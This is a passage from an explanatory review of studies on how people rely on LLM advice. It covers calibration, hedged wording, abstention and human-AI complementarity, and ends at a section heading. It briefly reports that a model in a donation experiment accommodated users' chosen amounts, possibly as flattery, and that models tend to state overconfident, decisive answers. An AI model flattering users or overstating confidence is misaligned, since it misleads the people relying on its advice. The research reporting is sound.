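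A model can also help people doubt its answer by giving arguments for the alternative. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their first experiment, with 192 people and questions about medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model, GPT-3.5, was right on three of every four questions. Everyone could question the model freely before giving a final answer. Half first read an LLM's arguments for each answer.

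People who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved. Neither group beat the model's 75%. In an unplanned analysis, however, the arguments helped people on the questions the model got wrong. They also made people move less towards the model's answer in general, which helps only when the model is wrong.

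People had to read more because of the arguments, and the probabilities they gave for their final answers were less accurate than the other group's. Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar, explaining the AI's top two options instead of only the top one, and also found no significant overall improvement.

Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model had got the question wrong beforehand. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from what it said, or both. Doing this takes effort and some skill, and people spent around seven minutes on each question. That may be worthwhile for a tenant with one important decision to make, but probably not for a clinician with a full waiting room.

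### Deciding before seeing the answer

People may also rely on a model too much because they see its answer before thinking about the problem. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a later experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, tested several ways to prevent this. The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds, or had to click a button to see the suggestion. Researchers call these three approaches cognitive forcing.

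When the system picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they faced one of the obstacles. The obstacles also raised error recovery from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI got 49% right on the same meals, so the obstacles undid only part of the harm from a wrong suggestion.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 56% without the obstacles and 57% with them. Given these totals, the formula implies that the agreement rate fell from about 72% to about 67%. The higher error recovery added nearly five percentage points to overall accuracy, but the fall in agreement removed almost four, because the system was right three times as often as it was wrong.

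The three obstacles did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting or clicking. People rated the system as more complex with the obstacles, but did not trust or like it significantly less. Later summaries sometimes exaggerate this drawback. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), for instance, reports that people gave the lowest ratings to the most effective obstacles, although neither the ratings nor the results differed significantly among the three obstacles.

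Deciding before seeing the model's answer could do harm when the model is much better than the person. The kidney specialists gave their own diagnoses before considering GPT-5's, and they often kept a wrong diagnosis when GPT-5's was right. The trial had no group who saw the suggestion first, so the order may not be the cause. Either way, those doctors overruled the model too often, which a measure against overreliance would not have addressed.

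Instead of following or overruling the model, people can admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which 35% of answers were "I don't know" when people had no advice, but only 1% when they had advice from an AI. Offering money for accuracy raised the 1% to 7% and made people more likely to overrule the advice. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, a possible bonus of £6 made no difference. But that bonus was much harder to aim for than a right answer, because people earned it only if GPT-3.5 later scored at least ten percentage points higher on similar questions by imitating their way of questioning it. For a tenant who can take the case to a free legal clinic, admitting uncertainty may be better than following or overruling the model.

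## What people think the model knows

A tenant who gets doubtful legal advice from an LLM can take it to a free clinic, but only if they realise it is doubtful. The probabilities the model calculates often give some indication of this. It calculates one for every possible next word, so when it answers a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks is a rough measure of its confidence. People normally don't see that number and have to judge from the text how far to trust the answer.

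### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Of all the answers in which a model has 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. Discrimination means having more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. (Usage varies, and *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses the word "calibration" for discrimination.)

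Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. Its confidence could follow any of these patterns:

| Confidence in the ten answers | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 70% in all ten | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% in the seven right answers, 60% in the three wrong ones | 0.215 | 1 |
| 90% in six answers (five of them right), 50% in the other four (two right) | 0.04 | 0.69 |

Researchers calculate calibration error by grouping the answers by confidence, taking the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging these differences, with larger groups given more weight. For the pattern with 95% and 60%, that is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.215. They measure discrimination by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties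 as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The pattern with 90% and 50% has 21 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in ten and the same confidence in nine, so the score is 14.5 ÷ 21, or 0.69.

Constant confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated here, but it doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. With the 95% and 60% pattern, checking every answer below 90% would catch all three mistakes, even though 60% is far too high for answers that are all wrong. Confidence can also be both poorly calibrated and no help in choosing what to check. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) describes a model that answered 8 of 12 factual questions correctly and reported about 100% confidence in all twelve.

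### How much readers miss

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The calibration gap is the difference in how well calibrated the two are, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

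In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o, which answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so the models did worse than usual. The small GPT-4o got 63% of these trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample.

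| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** (lower is better) | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination** (higher is better) | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
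| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Readers given ordinary explanations from any of the three models were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal confidence did much better. The calibration gap was less consistent: it was large for the two models that answered exam questions, mostly because readers overestimated them, but only 0.024 for GPT-4o. Knowing the subject didn't seem to help. Among readers of GPT-3.5's explanations, those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic scored 0.600 on discrimination and the others 0.579, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

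In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that the models had written to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. The explanations came in three lengths, from a single sentence of about nine words to a full explanation, typically 115 words for GPT-3.5. Readers' confidence closely followed how sure the explanation sounded. It also rose with length, although people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.54) than people who read the single sentence (0.57).

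The wording in this experiment did not depend on the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where they happened to match, such as those where "I am not sure" accompanied an answer in which the model had little confidence. Both calibration and discrimination improved, as the table shows. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. But when they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers still scored 0.649 on discrimination, compared with 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

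Matched wording made people better at recognising doubtful answers, but it did not help them answer the questions themselves, because they didn't know enough to replace those answers with better ones. In the exam experiments, people gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

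Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models explain answers confidently, even when their internal confidence is low, because people who rate responses during training may prefer detailed, convincing ones. Another possibility is that once a model has committed to an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. They tested neither idea, but a later finding fits the second. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models have more confidence in their own answer than in the same answer from a user, whether or not it is right. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it made the model less overconfident.

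### Newer models

All three models are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones. The closest later test is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). It used DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, and problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that participants could rarely solve themselves. Each person saw eight of R1's answers, four of them wrong, and judged whether each was right.

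People who saw only the answers judged 53.8% of them correctly, and those who also saw R1's full chain of thought judged 60.4% correctly. When half of the answers are right, this percentage is equivalent to the measure of discrimination, so the second group scored about 0.60, the same as the readers of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it gives no sign that longer reasoning from a better model has closed the gap.

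In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the chain of thought accepted more right answers than people who didn't (75.0% vs. 60.4%) and about as many wrong ones (54.0% vs. 54.2%). The paper's conclusion that reasoning persuades people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right is stronger than these figures support. Showing people arguments for and against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers to 46.9%, while they accepted 67.7% of the right ones. That reduction would be the study's most useful result if it held up, but each group had only 25 people, and a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

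Telling people how confident a model is helps only if that confidence is reliable, and its reliability varies among current models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, finds that models, like people, are overconfident on average. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate of 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Five models scored worse on a combined measure of confidence and accuracy than they would have by guessing at random and reporting suitably low confidence.

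### When the advice is wrong

Trusting a model too much does the most harm when the model is wrong, and *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* focuses on that case. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. People could decline to answer any question. Written sources rarely mention such details, and Step 3.5 Flash, which gave the advice, almost always got them wrong.

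People with AI rarely said "I don't know", even when they had to ask for its advice. In one experiment, they said it 3% of the time, compared with 44% for people without AI. When accuracy earned them nothing, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right on average, and people with AI got 9.2%. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so bad advice must have led them to wrong answers on some questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as on some they would have left unanswered.

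In one of the experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues measured people's confidence. Without AI, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 and people got 28% right, so on the whole they had a good idea of how much they knew. With AI, it averaged 75.9 and they got 10% right.

The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing, so answering made sense only for someone more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, payment raised accuracy among people with AI from 10% to 17%, but they still declined only 2% of the time. At those rates, the average person would lose about 38 cents over the six questions with AI and about 8 cents without it. In the next experiment, with a reminder of the payment beside every question, people with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, and asked for advice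 on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Small payments therefore made people with AI more careful, but not nearly as careful as people without it.

These experiments are good evidence of how people treat wrong answers, but they can't show whether advice does harm on average, because the researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong. In the formula for joint accuracy, *p* was therefore close to zero, so the 9.2% is almost entirely error recovery. If people had accepted right answers 90% of the time and recovered from wrong ones at the observed rate, the model would have needed to be right on only about 23% of the questions for people to do as well with it as without it.

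Newer models might well manage that. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. People can sensibly say "I don't know" less often when a model is usually right. No one has tested whether people would still decline so rarely with such a model, or whether they would notice the questions it can't answer.

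### Probabilities

A model's output could include the probability that its answer is right. The reader could then judge whether that probability is high enough for the decision they face.

A model's stated confidence has to discriminate between right and wrong answers, though, and often it doesn't. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a test in which 13 models, most of them small, judged answers and stated their confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average confidence was 0.005 higher when they judged correctly than when they judged incorrectly. Asking for confidence after the model has solved the problem can help. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.500 on discrimination, no better than chance, when it stated its confidence before solving a mathematics problem, and 0.791 when it did so afterwards.

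Even good confidence scores may not improve people's decisions. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, using an earlier kind of AI system, in which confidence scores helped people trust the system more appropriately but did not make their decisions more accurate. On the visual puzzles that Cohen and colleagues used, by contrast, people who saw probabilities did best, although those probabilities did not come from an LLM.

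### Hedged wording

Phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" fit more naturally into a conversation than a percentage, and the matched-wording results suggest that readers respond to them sensibly. But the model and the reader may not mean the same thing by them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that models rank such phrases by likelihood much as people do, but attach inflated probabilities to them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) tries to fix this by training models to choose phrases according to the probabilities that people, on average, associate with them. Without such training, models tend to favour decisive answers over expressing uncertainty, according to work by Ulmer and colleagues cited in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026).

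A confident tone can also stop people from checking. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. Much of the reasoning contained a planted error. Phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but did not significantly change how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the model. This seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues, who found that wording had a large effect on confidence. The likely reason is that most people have their own opinion on a moral question, whereas someone facing an unfamiliar exam question has little besides the model's wording to judge by.

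Hedging makes people ignore right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and adds "I'm not sure" to 30 answers, 20 of which are wrong. People would otherwise have followed all 30, but the warning leads them to reject 30% of them, or six wrong answers and three right ones. If they can find the right answer themselves in half of the six cases, they gain three right decisions and lose three, so the warnings don't increase the number of right decisions. If the model had added the warning to 30 answers at random, people would have gained about one right decision and lost about six.

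The objection therefore holds for people who have no other source of advice, unless the model's warnings are very accurate. It is much weaker when people have a reliable alternative. If they checked all nine dropped answers at a clinic that was always right, they would make six more right decisions and lose only the time spent on three unnecessary visits.

### Declining to answer

A model can decline to answer when it is unsure, instead of answering with a warning. This protects people who would ignore the warning, but it withholds many right answers if the model's confidence discriminates poorly between right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and scores 0.71 on discrimination, about average for published results. To reduce its errors to 5% of the answers it gives, the model would have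 to withhold 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it would answer about 38 and decline 62, including 39 it would have got right.

People dislike it when a model declines to answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people true answers, false answers and refusals written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones, but false answers still satisfied them more than refusals, which scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. When the model declined two of 18 questions, giving a short reason such as "I found conflicting information" raised the score to 1.9, but a reason made no significant difference when it declined four. The questions were not the participants' own, and false answers had no consequences for them, so people might appreciate refusals more in real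 life.

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people trust a model's answers more when it sometimes declines to give one, because people rated the remaining answers as no more accurate. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that the effect depends on how highly people rate their own financial skills. In their preregistered experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions and could revise each one after hearing from an AI. For some participants the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions, and everyone got advice on the last two. Among people who rated their skills highly, 53.3% of those whose AI had sometimes declined switched to its recommendation on the last two decisions, compared with 38.2% of those whose AI had always advised. Among everyone else, the rate was lower when the AI had sometimes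 declined (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but that difference could be chance. This second group was about three times as large, so the effects roughly cancelled out across all participants.

Unlike the people in the other study, these participants had read beforehand that the AI would give advice only when it judged this beneficial. This may be why some of them took its advice more seriously. The AI actually withheld advice at random, and the advice it gave was always sound, so the experiment measures how people react to an adviser described as selective but not the main benefit of a selective adviser, which is avoiding bad advice. Switching to the AI's recommendation wasn't always an improvement, because each decision had two good options and the AI recommended the other if someone had already chosen one.

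A model that declines to answer whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level applies the same standard to everybody. A tenant with £50 at stake might reasonably act on advice that has a 70% chance of being right, while a tenant facing eviction should get a second opinion. If both can see the answer and a well-calibrated probability that it is right, each can decide whether to act on it.

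## Advice that is liked, understood or acted on

A tenant who asks a model about a dispute can like the advice, believe it, understand the dispute better because of it, or do something they wouldn't otherwise have done. Any of these can happen without the others. Tenants may like a reassuring answer they don't quite believe, or believe they have a strong case and still not know what to do next. They may also send a letter the model drafted without understanding the law it relies on.

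Each outcome needs its own test. Ratings can show that people like advice, and asking how convincing it was gives some idea of whether they believe it. To find out whether people understand a subject better, researchers have to ask them something the advice did not directly answer. Researchers also need to know what people would have done without the advice before they can tell whether it changed what people did.

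People can follow a model's advice without changing what they had planned to do. A tenant who has already decided to sue, for example, follows the advice if the model recommends suing. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, most of the people who took a personal problem to GPT-4o said they had followed its advice, but that would include anyone the model had encouraged to carry on as planned.

### Convincing advice that changed little

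*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports a donation experiment in which 423 people decided how much of a possible £97 to give to a malaria charity, after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, another participant or nobody. The researchers truthfully told people whether their adviser was an AI or a person. People with an adviser named an amount before the conversation and could change it afterwards.

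| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, rated from 1 to 7 | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Average length of the adviser's messages in total | 525 words | 65 words | – |
| Advisers who supported what the person planned to do | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average donation suggested, if the adviser named one | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

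People also found the AI's advice more convincing and rated its quality higher, both by about 0.9 standard deviations. But the differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance. The paper's full title says that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, which is a little stronger than the data support. People advised by the AI gave £4.60 less than people with no adviser, with an uncertainty range from about £10 less to about £1 more.

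The advice probably changed so little because most of it supported what people already meant to do. No AI adviser openly challenged the person's plan, and only 3% of the human advisers did. The amounts people named at the start largely predicted what they finally gave. Naming an amount first, which people without an adviser did not have to do, may also have made them reluctant to change it.

Agreement doesn't seem to be what made the AI convincing, though. How much people felt the AI agreed with them was almost unrelated to how convincing they found it (a correlation of 0.11). However, people who felt that their adviser agreed with them, whether AI or human, were less likely to think it was manipulating them. A likelier reason the AI was convincing is that it more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations, while the human advisers were strangers who wrote very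 little. A friend or a professional might have done better.

Testing the model on its own would have given a misleading idea of the advice it gives people. When the researchers asked it how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations with people, it named an amount 64% of the time, and the average was £36.70. The researchers conclude that the model accommodated the user's point of view. That could be tact, since people would probably ignore an adviser who told them to give everything away, or flattery that made them comfortable with the amount they had already chosen.

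### Acting differently without understanding more

Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, found nearly the opposite pattern, in which people's spending changed but their understanding hardly did. The economists wanted to know why people who expect higher inflation don't adjust their spending as much as economic models predict, and hypothesized that people don't know what to do with the information. Someone who expects prices to rise faster could buy a car now, pay down a mortgage or move savings out of a bank account, but may do nothing if it isn't clear which makes sense.

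In July 2026, Gorodnichenko and Heil randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to four groups. One group learned the actual rate of past inflation. Another spent up to five minutes talking to an AI assistant about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. The third did both, and the fourth did neither.

With four groups, the researchers could measure whether the conversation changed how people responded to the same news. Suppose people plan to spend these amounts in a month (the figures are invented):

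| | No conversation | Conversation with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No inflation information** | $2,000 | $1,950 |
| **Inflation information** | $2,030 | $1,940 |

The information raises planned spending by $30 among people who have no conversation and lowers it by $10 among people who have one. The conversation therefore reduces the effect of the information by $40, in addition to lowering spending by $50 among people who receive no information. An experiment that compared only people who received both with people who received neither would show a $60 drop, but not that the information alone raises spending.

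In the real experiment, people mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But the conversation did little to change their uncertainty, their ideas about what drives inflation or their understanding of economic concepts. Gorodnichenko and Heil conclude that households may know what will happen without knowing what to do about it.

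This supports the idea that people can use advice without learning the subject behind it. But someone who spends five minutes asking how to afford groceries may well learn something useful about their own budget that a test of economic concepts wouldn't detect. Still, a household that cuts back only because an AI said so may not know when to stop, and would have to ask again if inflation fell or someone got a pay rise.

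People may also act on advice from a source they don't like. Musso and Kappes (2023) asked 138 people in one experiment and 578 in another whether they preferred a human or an AI adviser. The participants then played an investment game with real incentives, receiving advice from one or the other over 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. The researchers measured how far participants took the advice into account, and found that people who distrusted AI were still influenced by its advice. Musso explains in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* that aversion to AI matters because people tend to make poor financial judgements, and the aversion could stop them from benefiting from AI advice.

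People can tell a researcher that they prefer human advisers without losing anything, but in a game with incentives they may lose out by ignoring useful advice. A company that surveys its staff and finds they distrust its new AI tool therefore shouldn't assume that they will ignore it. It also shouldn't be reassured if they follow the tool's advice, because people can be swayed by bad advice too.

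### When a different decision is a better one

Suppose a landlord has kept a £600 deposit and offers to return £300 if the tenant drops the matter. If the tenant goes to court, there is a 70% chance of getting the full £600 and a 30% chance of losing and paying £100 in costs. Going to court is therefore worth 0.7 × £600 − 0.3 × £100 = £390 on average, £90 more than the offer. A model advises the tenant to go to court, and the tenant, who would otherwise have settled, does so.

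An expert who cares only about the average amount would call this the right decision, but 30 of every 100 tenants who made it would end up £400 worse off than if they had settled. For a tenant who needs £300 this week to secure a new flat, settling may be the better choice even though it is worth less on average.

An expert can judge a decision most clearly by comparing it with a known right answer, where one exists. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a question about a turtle's colour had one correct answer. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so their decisions were clearly worse. Most of the medical trials also allow this comparison, because their cases have established diagnoses. A decision about how much to give to charity has no known right answer, and neither do many other things people ask models about.

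Researchers can instead wait and see what happens. Luettgau and colleagues asked about people's well-being weeks later, and the trial in Nairobi tracked whether treatment failed. Outcomes matter more to people than an expert's verdict, but they depend on luck and on everything else that happens in the meantime. Going to court can be a good decision and still fail 30% of the time, so a study with a handful of tenants could easily make it look bad. A study would need many tenants, and a comparison group who decided without the model, to detect an average benefit of £90 when results differ by £700.

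Some advice also can't be judged by its outcome for decades, such as advice to a 30-year-old on how much to save for retirement. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated people following LLMs' financial advice, and therefore compared the advice with life-cycle theory instead. This theory says that people should smooth their spending over their lives by saving when they earn a lot and drawing on their savings when they earn little. Following the advice would move most of the people surveyed closer to what the theory prescribes. This is evidence that the advice is good by that standard, but the simulations assumed that people would follow it.

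In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) linked real investors' conversations with an AI assistant to their trades and holdings. An American wealth management platform had introduced the assistant, which was based on ChatGPT and Gemini, in November 2024. Any of three results was plausible. Sound advice could lead people to spread their money more widely, easier research could lead them to bet on individual companies, or an assistant that agreed with everything could leave their behaviour unchanged, much as in the donation experiment.

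After people began using the assistant, the share of their investment going into index funds, which hold small pieces of many companies, rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. Baldinger judged the change by return loss, the expected return investors give up by holding too few different investments for the risk they take. If a well-spread portfolio is expected to earn 7% a year and a concentrated one with the same risk 6%, the return loss is one percentage point. Using the assistant reduced return loss by an average of 0.43 percentage points, which would be about $430 a year on $100,000.

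The benefit was larger for investors with less diversified portfolios, whose return loss fell by 1.01 points, more than twice the average. Someone who already holds a broad mix of funds has little to gain from being told to diversify. But the people who most need help don't always get the most from a model. In the simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, people with low financial literacy ended up poorer because they said less about their situation. The investment platform already had records of people's holdings, so its assistant may have depended less on what they thought to mention.

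The study did not randomly assign which investors used the assistant, or when. Baldinger compared how portfolios changed as different people started using it at different times, which controls for differences between investors that stay constant. But some people may have started using the assistant because they had just decided to sort out their finances, in which case part of the improvement would have happened anyway. The study also measures expected rather than actual returns, and a better portfolio doesn't show that the investor now understands diversification.

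Researchers can use a theory to judge whether advice is sensible only if it is also clear what the advice is being compared with. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which most of the LLMs tested recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did. The extra caution hardly reduced long-term swings in value, and over two decades it could cost someone who invested £100,000 as much as £42,000 in returns. This is compatible with what Choukhmane and colleagues found, because advice can be worse than a professional's and still better than what people do by themselves. The comparison with what people do by themselves is the relevant one for someone who would never pay an adviser. Professionals' fees also wiped out much of their advantage in the study.

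The standard matters even more for the experiment on inflation. In a textbook model, people who expect prices to rise faster have a reason to buy sooner, if interest rates don't rise as much. By that standard, advice to cut back could push some households in the wrong direction. But a family whose wages won't keep up with prices may have to cut back to avoid debt. A change in average spending is good evidence that the AI's advice influenced people, but it isn't evidence by itself that they decided better, because it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

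To tell whether the households decided better, researchers would have to know what each one was trying to achieve. They could ask people about their goals before the conversation, then check whether those who talked to the AI made choices that served these goals better than people who didn't. The donation experiment came close by recording how much people meant to give before they talked to anyone, but that amount doesn't show what they wanted their donation to achieve. Someone might plan to give £20 to protect a few families from malaria, then learn that £20 buys fewer mosquito nets than they thought. Giving more would then be a better decision by their own standard, although it departs from their plan.

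Goals can also change during the conversation, sometimes for the better. A tenant who only wanted the money back may learn that the landlord has broken the law and decide that other tenants should know. But a changed goal can also be an excuse. The donation paper cites earlier experiments by Dana and colleagues in which people used uncertainty about the consequences of their choices to act more selfishly, and an agreeable model could easily supply such excuses. People who accept one may feel satisfied with their decision, so asking them right afterwards whether it served their goals would not reveal the problem. A better test would be to ask again a few weeks later, while showing them the goals they stated at the start.

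## When a person and a model together beat either alone

People can decide better with a model's help than without it and still do worse than the model alone, as the kidney specialists who saw GPT-5's suggestions did. Augmentation means that a person and a model together do better than the person alone. Complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, means that they do better together than either does alone.

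Suppose people alone get 60% of some decisions right and a model alone gets 80%. If people using the model get 75% right, their 15-point gain is augmentation, but they still do worse than the model alone. Complementarity would require them to get more than 80% right.

The comparison that matters depends on whether the model could in practice decide alone. A clinic that can't legally let a model diagnose patients by itself only needs to know whether its doctors do better with the model than without it. If the law let the model diagnose alone, the clinic would also need to know whether doctors using the model do better than the model by itself.

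### What 106 experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) went through 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported results for people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. These papers covered 106 experiments and 370 comparisons (effect sizes). They came out between January 2020 and June 2023, so they cover no models released later.

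To combine experiments with different scoring, the researchers expressed each comparison in standard deviations. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, with an uncertainty range from 0.53 to 0.74. But they scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a range from 0.07 to 0.39 lower. So AI usually helped people, but on average it would have been better to use the better of the two alone.

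The second comparison, with the better of the person or the AI alone, slightly understates the benefit of combining them. If people and the AI are equally good, whichever happens to score higher in a small experiment becomes the standard, even though luck contributed to its lead. The results also varied enormously between experiments, far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

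The result depended largely on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its score by 0.54 standard deviations on average. When people were better, adding the AI raised their score by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same study that had the same design and the same AI accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
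|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, but they did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that people who are good at identifying birds can more often supply the right answer when the AI is wrong. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they rejected any of its right answers. On either explanation, complementarity will get rarer as models overtake people at more tasks.

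The type of task mattered too. When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, the person and model together scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 above. The gain in creative tasks could be chance, since only 34 of the comparisons involved them, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

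Vaccaro and colleagues think the reason is that people and AI can share creative work. A person who has an idea for a picture can leave the routine details to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. The average gain in those three was 0.22, but the range, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to conclude much.

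The finding about creative tasks doesn't help a tenant much in deciding whether to sue. A tenant and a model may well write a better letter to the landlord together than either would alone, but the letter could still demand money the tenant has no right to.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. They suggest that researchers pay less attention to these features and more to how people and AI divide the work.

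### Whether people had a chance to learn

People can't learn much about when to trust an unfamiliar AI system if they use it for half an hour and never find out which of its answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, point out that most of the 74 papers tested people under roughly these conditions. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only ten of the 74 included outcome feedback, telling people the right answer after each case.

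Berger and colleagues reanalysed all 370 comparisons, grouping them by whether people had feedback. Positive numbers in the table, again in standard deviations, mean that people and AI together beat the better of the two alone. Each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the researchers' assumptions.

| | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference (a separate estimate) |
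|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Experiments where the AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

Feedback seemed to make no difference when the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help people outperform the AI only if feedback lets them learn how reliable the AI is. They argue that the earlier, pessimistic result came largely from the design of the experiments. They also think their estimates may be too low, because most studies reported only an average over all cases, including early ones, before people had time to learn.

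This is a good objection to treating the average loss as a fact about people, but the evidence that feedback would turn the loss into a gain is much weaker. The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 comparisons, and its range includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the factors that Vaccaro's team had recorded, one at a time, and the pattern remained, but there may be others that nobody recorded.

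Learning also doesn't necessarily lead to complementarity. In three studies with results for each case, people gradually came to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful information about how well it was doing. That brings their score closer to the AI's, and following it every time would match it, but to beat it they have to learn which of its answers are wrong.

Feedback is scarce outside the laboratory, too. A tenant may have only one dispute over a deposit in a lifetime, and a doctor may never hear whether a diagnosis was right. A hospital could let its doctors practise with a model on old cases whose diagnoses are known, though it might have to repeat the practice whenever it changed the model.

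### The break-even point

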